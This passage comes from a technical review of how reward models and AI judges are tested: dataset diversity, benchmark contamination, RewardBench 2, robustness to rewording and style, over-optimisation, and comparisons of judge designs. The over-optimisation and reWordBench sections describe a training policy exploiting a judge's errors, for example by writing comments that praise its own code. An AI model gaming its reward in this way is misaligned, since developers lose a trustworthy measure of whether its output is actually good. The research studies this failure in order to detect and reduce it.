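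The method can also measure how much annotators differ on each feature, which a count of annotators can't. Movva and colleagues let each feature's effect vary between annotators in Community Alignment and estimated the standard deviation of those effects. The standard deviation was 0.42 for using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists and at most 0.22 for any other feature.

### From description to repair

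Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal feature affects a judge. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (random guessing would get 25 per cent). Accuracy on the other parts did not change significantly.

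This is unusually direct evidence that a description of a dataset can identify the cause of a judge's errors. However, the pairs already contrasted refusing with complying, so the repair replaced the voters' verdicts with the researchers' own without adding diversity. The same repair would not work for a contrast the dataset lacks.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate those labels and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Their features therefore can't show whether a judge can learn to recognise right answers from a dataset. The effects are also correlations, so annotators may have been responding to something else that accompanies a feature.

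*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that relies more on language models. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain each label, and the method keeps those that help the model reconstruct the labels. Because it starts from labels, it can't list measurable preferences in advance. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

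Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model why someone might choose each option, then condensed the reasons into named dimensions. For language model responses, 15 dimensions, such as conciseness and emotional resonance, captured only 6 per cent of the variance in embedding differences. For moral dilemmas, 10 dimensions captured 15 per cent.

Yet those ten dimensions were enough to predict people's choices relatively well. Models restricted to them predicted held-out choices about dilemmas 8.1 points more accurately than models restricted to ten random directions, and at least as well as models that used the ten directions with the most variance. Much of the variation in embeddings therefore seems to have little to do with what people prefer, and a high Vendi score for response differences may partly reflect this irrelevant variation.

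### Which measures predict accuracy

Su and colleagues did not test whether their 21 measures predict how well a trained model performs, and there seems to be little evidence of this kind for judges. The closest test is by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Their measure, connectivity, depends on both the training pairs and the responses the judge will later meet:

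connectivity = the smallest value, over all possible judges f and g, of (average squared disagreement between f and g about reward gaps in the training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt)

If connectivity is near zero, two judges can agree on the training data and still disagree in use. For a linear reward, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it measures coverage in the worst-covered direction, whereas the Vendi score measures overall spread. Pukdee and colleagues proved that a judge is accurate when connectivity is high relative to the judge's complexity and most test pairs have a large margin, or gap in true reward. When the margin is large, a moderate error won't reverse the ranking.

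They then trained four judges, one per dataset, each a linear head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings trained on 10,000 pairs. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback test set, with new labels from a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Reddit replies | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
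| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, produced the two least accurate judges, and the Reddit data did well despite its small margin. But HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of SafeRLHF and produced a slightly less accurate judge. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it came from the same source as the test. Four datasets are too few to establish how strongly connectivity predicts accuracy.

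The result was clearer in simulations, where low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. One would expect this of a worst-case measure, since the direction the data covers worst may not affect anyone's preferences. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

A study of language model ensembles also suggests that a diversity score's predictive value depends on how similarity is measured. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the same formula to calculate two Vendi scores for each ensemble, one from semantic similarity and one from an inferred similarity between the processes that generate the models' outputs. Among ensembles of equal ability, those with higher process-based scores tended to have fewer wrong majority votes, with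 a correlation of −0.21 across ten benchmarks. The semantic score's correlation with wrong votes was −0.15 to −0.18 on its own, but almost zero after the researchers controlled for the process-based score.

### Variety or consistency in preference strength

Greater diversity can also make a dataset worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that pairs should be alike in having a strong preference. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF and measured the strength of each preference as the absolute gap between the two responses' scores. They then kept only the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on them and used it for RLHF. GPT-4 compared the resulting policy's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows how often the policy won, with the share of pairs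 kept in brackets.

| Base model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the table reports the best of several subset sizes, but large-gap subsets beat random ones of the same size in almost every comparison. Filtering improved the policies even though reward models trained on filtered and random data were about equally accurate at ranking held-out pairs. All the prompts came from HH-RLHF, so the results don't show how either kind of reward model would generalise.

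Lin and colleagues explain the benefit with a formula for the error from giving each pair one label instead of many. One factor shrinks as preferences become stronger and more consistent, but the other grows with the reward gap. If the model's probability p is correct, the squared error for a single pair is (1 − p)² × (log(p / (1 − p)))², which is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.08 at p = 0.8 and 0.02 at p = 0.95. So the formula alone doesn't show that weak preferences are harmful.

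Wrong labels are a more convincing explanation. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs again, it agreed with the original label for 83 per cent of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but for fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. The information matrix gives the most weight to pairs with small gaps, which is justified only if their labels are sampled from people's actual preferences. If many of those labels are wrong, the benefit of removing the pairs can outweigh the loss of their contrasts.

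Performance was generally best when 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs were kept, and it fell with stricter filtering. Lin and colleagues suggest that the judge learned an oversimplified preference from the pairs that remained.

The reward model that measures the gaps may also misjudge some kinds of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several open datasets and found that it often scored the rejected response higher. Such a pair may have a bad label, or the reward model may have scored it wrongly. In the worked example, a judge with weights (0.693, 0.693) gives a pair a gap of 1.39 when the correct answer is longer and a gap of 0 when it is shorter. Filtering by gap with that judge would discard all 20 pairs that separate correctness from length. A developer could avoid this by filtering each kind of contrast separately, so that the rare kinds keep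 their share of the data.

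## Testing judges outside their training data

The diversity of a preference dataset only loosely predicts a judge's accuracy, so developers also test finished judges on material outside the dataset. A test of generalisation changes one thing from training and holds the rest fixed. It can change the prompts, the models that generate responses, the standard for what counts as good, the language (as in the translated tests discussed earlier), or only the wording.

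*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied prompts and generators separately. The team trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback examples with responses from 17 generators. Four other generators then answered both the training prompts and a set of unseen ones. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled both the training and test data, so the labeling standard was the same for both.

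On unseen prompts, a conventionally trained reward model's rankings agreed less with ArmoRM's when the generators were also new. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, was 0.705 for familiar generators and 0.587 for new ones. Without ties, this means agreement fell from about 85 to 79 per cent of pairs. The new generators were all small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer. If their answers were closer in quality than those in UltraFeedback, they would be harder for any judge to rank, so unfamiliar writing may not account for the whole drop.

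### How test scores become inflated

A held-out test measures generalisation only if the judge has not trained on its items. *RewardBench* (2024) takes many of its roughly 3,000 pairs from existing public tests, and warns that some judges might have trained on two of these, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

Overlap can also arise without anyone copying a test. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and it ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8 per cent. The RewardBench team then told them that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the data might overlap with the test. Llama-3.1-405B had generated those prompts, and the team suspected that the model's own training data had included the test prompts. A model trained on test items can reproduce them in any dataset it helps to generate. Two other widely used datasets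 had the same problem.

When Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs, their reward models improved, so the overlap had not simply inflated the score. On RewardBench 2, which came out later, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 75.8 per cent when trained on the original data and 75.3 per cent when trained on the cleaned data. A shared prompt may matter little if the responses and labels differ from those in the test.

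Reusing a public test inflates scores even when the test doesn't overlap with the training data. Suppose 100 judges are all 90 per cent accurate and make independent errors. On 3,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of 0.55 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 91.4 per cent by luck. If the judges' true accuracy is 40 per cent on a domain with 160 items, the best score there will be about 50 per cent.

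Developers who adjust their training data until a test score rises can raise it by much more than luck would. Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 per cent on RewardBench by filtering their data further, but wrote that they could not tell whether this was overfitting. Malik and colleagues found indirect evidence of such tuning among public judges. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 for 17 judges they had trained themselves, but a weaker correlation for judges from other developers, which suggests that some of those developers had optimised for RewardBench.

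A judge can also do better on a test just because its training data came from a similar source. The table shows part of Liu and colleagues' comparison of public preference datasets in their later work on Skywork-Reward-V2. The human-preference test uses votes from LMArena.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Human-preference test | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
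| Prometheus 2 | 86.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0% | 64.7% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| Arena votes (100k release) | 74.5% | 52.2% | 69.4% | 58.4% |

Training on the Arena votes gave the best result on the Arena test and the worst on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Prometheus 2 scored a point higher than UltraFeedback on RewardBench but almost 14 points lower on RewardBench 2. RewardBench scores are often a poor basis for choosing a dataset.

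Test designers have two main ways to avoid testing judges on data similar to their training data. One is to leave out judges known to have trained on similar data, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does, but this works only when developers disclose their data. The other is to use new prompts, as Malik and colleagues did.

### RewardBench 2 and the meaning of a lower score

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six domains. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unreleased messages from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked that none appeared in 20 common evaluations of language models. The responses come from 20 models, apart from some that people wrote. A judge has to pick one good response out of four, except in the domain for questions with several right answers.

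The method for producing wrong answers varies by domain. For precise instructions, all four responses come from the same generator and a program checks which one obeys the instruction, so overall writing quality is little help in identifying the right one. For factual accuracy, some wrong answers contain ordinary errors, and others come from models told to insert subtle ones. Judges found the ordinary errors harder to detect. The team discarded about 30 per cent of the factual items because GPT-4o and Claude did not agree on which answer was right. This made the labels more reliable, but probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

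These are some of the leading scores in the paper, which dates from 2025. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

| Domain (scores in %) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 73.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 40.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
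| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 93.2 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

Leading judges scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The items may be harder, the extra options lower the score for guessing from 50 to 25 per cent, and the judges may fail to generalise. The effect of the extra options is the easiest to estimate. If a judge ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability p, the Bradley-Terry model extended to four options gives

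P(right answer ranks first of four) = o / (o + 3), where o = p / (1 − p)

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 per cent on RewardBench, so o is about 15 and the formula gives 83 per cent. The change of format could explain around 10 of the 18 points this judge lost, even if each comparison were as easy as before. The estimate is rough because the two tests also average their domains differently.

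The other 8 points could come from harder items or from a failure to generalise, and the total score can't separate the two. Separating them takes a control, such as the same items in another form or another judge built from the same base model. Malik and colleagues provide the second kind of control with three judges based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The judge trained on Tulu data scored 75.4 per cent on facts and 76.2 per cent on staying on topic. The judge trained on Skywork data scored 62.5 and 92.3 per cent, and the judge trained on both datasets scored 74.3 and 90.7 per cent. All three had the same base model and were tested on the same items, so the differences in their scores reflect their training data.

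### The same items in different words

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by rewriting RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some rewrites follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. A third group targets particular subjects, for instance by shortening variable names in Python code.

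All ten judges tested, seven reward models and three generative judges, lost accuracy on the rewritten items. The reward model that scored highest on the original items no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 rewrites. In one example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 reversed its preference after a paraphrase changed a few words.

Wu and colleagues also found a shortcut in RewardBench itself. In every mathematics item, the correct response has its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, one judge's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Part of its original score had come from recognising the format, which doesn't require having seen any test items in training.

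On some rewrites, some judges scored below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Difficulty alone would push a judge towards guessing, so a score well below 50 per cent means something in the rewritten text systematically misled it. The largest drops usually came from deliberately misleading rewrites, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the wrong code. Such text is rare in ordinary use, but a policy in training could learn to write comments that praise its own code.

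Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 in the standard way, and its accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points across all rewrites, depending on the part of RewardBench. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy less, by 5 to 12 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning.

RM-Bench (2024) tests whether a judge puts style ahead of substance. It has about 1,300 pairs on chat, mathematics, code and safety, with each response written in several styles. The right response has the more elaborate style in the easy version and the plainer style in the hard version. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) prompted two Qwen3 models to act as judges and compared them with reward models that they had trained from the same two models.

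| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, medium | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 78.1% | 79.5% | 70.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a reward model | 86.3% | 84.6% | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 81.9% | 81.0% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained as a reward model | 89.9% | 85.8% | 70.7% | 56.2% |

Preference training raised accuracy by 8 points on RewardBench and by about 5 on the easy pairs, but lowered it by 7 to 9 on the hard ones. Both base models did better on the hard pairs without the training, so those pairs can't have been too difficult for them. The pattern is consistent with the reward models having learned to favour elaborate style. Another possible cause is that prompted models, unlike reward models, can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which would matter most on the hard pairs.

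### A different standard for each prompt

Most tests, including the creative writing test WritingPreferenceBench, apply one standard of quality throughout. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the best response depends on the style the user wants. Language models answered each of 1,097 questions in four styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote four new prompts per question, each suited to only one of the answers. The prompts for a question about armed robbery include requests for a precise legal definition and for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether the judge's ranking stays the same when the wording changes.

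Zhou and Li tested 24 judge configurations. Consistency in the table is the share of cases where the judge gave the four answers the same ranking under all three phrasings.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
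| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

A prompted general-purpose model scored highest, at 49.27 per cent, and the best trained reward model scored 0.11 points lower. Under the formula above, a judge with 70 per cent pairwise accuracy would score 44 per cent on best-of-four, so the larger number of options is enough to explain the fall from 70 to 49 per cent. Zhou and Li instead treat the fall as a sign that judges struggle to pick the best of several answers.

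Scores on RMGAP are lower than on RewardBench 2, where the same Skywork judge averaged 78.4 per cent, even though most RewardBench 2 questions also offer four answers. All four answers in RMGAP are meant to be competent, which makes them harder to separate than one right answer and three wrong ones. Reward models and DPO models did worst on mathematics and code, where a correct solution leaves less room for differences in style. Generative judges generally did worst on writing tasks, which had the longest answers. The researchers inspected a fifth of the data by hand but did not measure how often people choose the intended answer, so the highest score a judge could reach is unknown.

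Still, a judge could plausibly fail to generalise. Ordinary preference datasets seldom include both a prompt for which the terse answer is right and a similar prompt for which it is wrong. Without that contrast, the labels mainly show which style annotators like on average.

Some of the lowest scores arise because the scoring counts ties as errors. Malik and colleagues found that generative judges often give several responses the same rating. When Qwen2.5-7B rated each answer separately, its pairwise accuracy was 43.8 per cent, which is below chance. The consistency measure is also strict, because a judge that always picks the right answer still fails if it swaps the third and fourth answers.

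### Over-optimisation

These tests use a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training can learn to produce responses unlike those in any such set. Over-optimisation occurs when the judge's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stops improving or falls.

Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's responses to a prompt contain confident jargon that the judge overrates. If a developer tests the judge on pairs sampled from this policy, about 2 per cent of the pairs will include such a response, so the error lowers measured accuracy by at most 2 points. In best-of-N sampling, the judge selects such a response whenever at least one appears among the N samples. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15 per cent for N = 16 and 47 per cent for N = 64.

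Reinforcement learning can make rare responses common. The formula behind DPO weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score. If 1 per cent of responses are full of jargon and these score 2 points higher than all the others, their share rises to 7 per cent when β is 1 and to 60 per cent when β is 0.4. The judge's average score rises with that share, even though annotators hardly ever saw responses of this kind.

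Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs, smaller reward models trained on those labels, and the researchers optimised a policy against each smaller model while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. They fitted it with two formulas:

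best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores.

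Hong and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in 2025, using ArmoRM as the gold model to test a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The judge's score rose throughout training, but ArmoRM's score stagnated in the second half. When they trained the judge with an extra penalty on extreme scores, ArmoRM's score kept rising. The policy could therefore still improve, and the stagnation came from the first judge. Hong and colleagues think the usual loss makes some of the judge's internal representations grow very large, which distorts its scores on unfamiliar text.

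A gold model only approximates human judgment, and it can be biased too. When Liu and colleagues built their Skywork data in 2024, they noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter versions, and they suspected a bias caused by distribution shift. A policy that gets higher scores from ArmoRM may partly be learning to exploit ArmoRM's errors.

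Tests without a gold model have found similar failures, such as the overconfident policy in Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a length penalty.

### What test accuracy predicts

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a judge's usefulness. In the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Scores in the factual accuracy domain predicted the results best.

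The generator was deliberately weak. Stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of judge mattered less, so the correlation may be lower for the models developers use now.

The same Tulu model was trained by reinforcement learning with each of 17 judges. The model averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before this training, and a version trained with DPO reached 60.3. The table shows five of these judges. Its last two columns average different sets of evaluations, so they can't be compared with each other.

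| Judge's base model | Judge's preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

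Nine of the judges were reasonably accurate, used a Tulu base model, and were trained on prompts like those used in reinforcement learning. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all ended between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of about 0.7 with the best-of-16 result and about −0.25 with the policy's result. With only nine judges, the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero. A very low RewardBench 2 score did predict a bad policy, and the judge trained on reversed labels made the policy much worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

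Of the 17 judges, the three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best responses in best-of-16 sampling. Yet the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Weakening the drift penalty did not close the gap, and scores on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench also did not predict it.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the judge and the policy should come from the same lineage, but their evidence does not cover unrelated model families. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. The team also tested only judges that split text into tokens as the policy does, so a judge with a different tokenizer, such as one based on Qwen, might do better or worse. They report the best result for each policy across several settings and stages of training, which would hide a late decline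 from over-optimisation.

Best-of-16 may be easier to predict because it stays close to the generator. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16, while the policy in Hong and colleagues' experiment reached at least 7.5. The responses in a fixed test are much more like those in best-of-16 than those from a policy late in training. Neither this difference nor the experiments explain why the judge's lineage matters.

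Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who need a judge for reinforcement learning to apply a leading judge's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than simply downloading the judge with the highest score.

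## Which judge designs generalise further from the same data

A developer who can't collect more preference pairs can still choose how the judge computes its verdict, whether it reasons first, and how far training may change the base model. Each choice affects how the judge evaluates responses that the pairs did not cover. Measuring the effect of one choice requires training both designs on the same pairs, starting from the same base model, which many published comparisons don't do.

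### Explicit and implicit rewards

Researchers call the score from a reward model's head explicit, to distinguish it from a DPO policy's implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same preference data and the same three base models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit judge was more accurate in 52 per cent of experiments on held-out pairs from the training source, and in over 90 per cent on pairs from other sources. Across five distribution shifts, the implicit judges lost 3 per cent accuracy on average and 7 per cent at most.

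Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to wording. If the base model is frozen, one training step on a pair changes an explicit judge's score for a new response by

change = step size × (1 − P) × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Here h is the list of numbers the base model uses to represent a prompt and response, and P is the predicted probability of the label. A new response that means the same as the preferred one usually has a similar h, so training that raises the preferred response's score raises the new one's too. Training an implicit judge raises a response's score by making its exact tokens more probable. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making "agree" more likely can make "yes" less likely in the same position, which can lower the score of a response with the same meaning.

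In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit judges to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both designs ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit judges were still right every time, while the implicit judges were right about 2 per cent of the time.

The effect was smaller with ordinary preference data. The table averages six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

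| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit judges generalised better to new wording but not to every new subject. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit judges were 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues did not establish why. Some of the mathematics pairs come from RewardBench, where right and wrong answers have different formats, so those results may partly reflect formatting. Lin and colleagues tested mainly chat, instructions and summaries, which may be why they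 found a more consistent advantage for explicit judges.

A judge can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Their implicit judges recognised valid routes 99.3 per cent of the time but never wrote one. This counts against an older explanation for why implicit judges generalise less well, which was that a DPO policy has to learn to write good responses, a harder task than recognising them.

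### Reward models and reasoning judges on creative writing

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict might use knowledge that the preference pairs never tested, such as what makes a poem original. Evidence for this comes from WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including poetry, fiction and advertising.

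Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. A filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Trained annotators then rated responses from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different. These steps prevent a judge from relying much on correctness or length. But in English, the lengths of the preferred responses had a standard deviation three times that of the rejected ones, so unusually long responses may still have been identifiable as the preferred ones.

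| Judge | Design | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Trained to reason | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 46.8% | 51.2% |
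| AceMath-7B | Reward model | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | General model, prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model, prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | General model, prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The four reward models averaged 52.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8 per cent for generative judges that reason, but that figure is one judge's English score. The three reasoning judges averaged about 65 per cent over both languages. Two of them had the same size and kind of training but different base models, and their English scores differed by 25 points, about twice the average gap between reasoning judges and reward models. The reward models' average is also uncertain, because the English results for AceMath-7B and the larger Skywork judge are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

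Accuracy ranged from 18 per cent for AceMath-7B on Chinese poetry to 92 per cent for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English poetry. Single judges varied almost as much between genres. The larger Skywork judge, for example, scored 22 per cent on English scripts and 82 per cent on Chinese poetry. Small samples probably explain part of this variation. The Chinese poetry scores are consistent with a set of only about 11 pairs, so 18 per cent would be two correct answers.

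Ying and colleagues also prompted 14 general-purpose models to act as judges, which averaged 53.9 per cent. Models that reason at length did no better than the others. o3 scored 42 per cent on 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50 per cent to be chance, so it must have systematically favoured texts that the annotators rated lower. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Its preference training may have helped, but the judges differed in both base model and data, so this test can't separate the causes.

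RMGAP's results suggest the opposite, since generative judges generally did worst on writing there. However, RMGAP counts the answer whose style suits the prompt as correct, while WritingPreferenceBench rewards originality.

### Comparisons with matched training

When trained on the same data, reward models tend to do better on familiar data and generative judges on unfamiliar data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both designs on the same pairs from Unified-Feedback, once with 40,000 pairs and once with 400,000. The reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs, but the generative judges were more accurate on RewardBench, by about 6 points when the base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

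Two differences could explain these generative judges' advantage. They see both responses together, and they use the base model's existing word-predicting layer instead of a new head. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading two responses and an instruction makes the training task harder, which discourages overfitting. Written reasoning cannot explain the advantage, because the judges output only "A" or "B". The loss function cannot explain it either. If z(A) and z(B) are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, the probability of "A" is sigmoid(z(A) − z(B)), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula.

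Reward models keep their advantage on familiar data even when judges are trained to reason. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,000 examples. On held-out data, Kendall's tau averaged 0.72 for the reward model and 0.61 for a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason and then write scores. The written scores seem to be part of the problem, because a numerical head that read the same reasoning ranked responses much more accurately than they did.

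Their own design, LatentRM, combines the two. A generator writes its reasoning, and a head computes a score for each response from the model's internal state just before the written score. The generator is then rewarded for reasoning that makes the correct ranking more likely:

reward for the reasoning = log P(annotators' ranking | prompt, responses, reasoning)

LatentRM reached 0.759 on the held-out data. A simpler hybrid, which trained the generator and the numerical head on separate objectives, reached 0.756, so most of LatentRM's gain came from combining reasoning with a numerical head. The plain reward model still scored highest on safety, at 0.93 against 0.85 for LatentRM. Lee and colleagues report that LatentRM also outperformed the other designs outside the training distribution.

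The benefit of reasoning may depend on model size. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning judges overtook reward models only above 14 billion parameters, but it compared released judges with different training data.

A correct verdict also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since a judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. These figures may be somewhat high, because a judge can notice a real fault that the human annotator did not mention.

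### Judges given written criteria

A written criterion can specify a preference that the training pairs left open. In the worked example with correctness and length, the first 100 pairs did not determine whether a short correct answer should beat a long wrong one. A developer can settle this by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt saying that correctness matters and length does not. An ordinary reward model is not trained to treat that sentence as an instruction, because nothing in its training linked such sentences to the labels. A generative judge can apply the criterion if it can tell which answer is correct and still follows instructions, which some fine-tuned judges no longer do.

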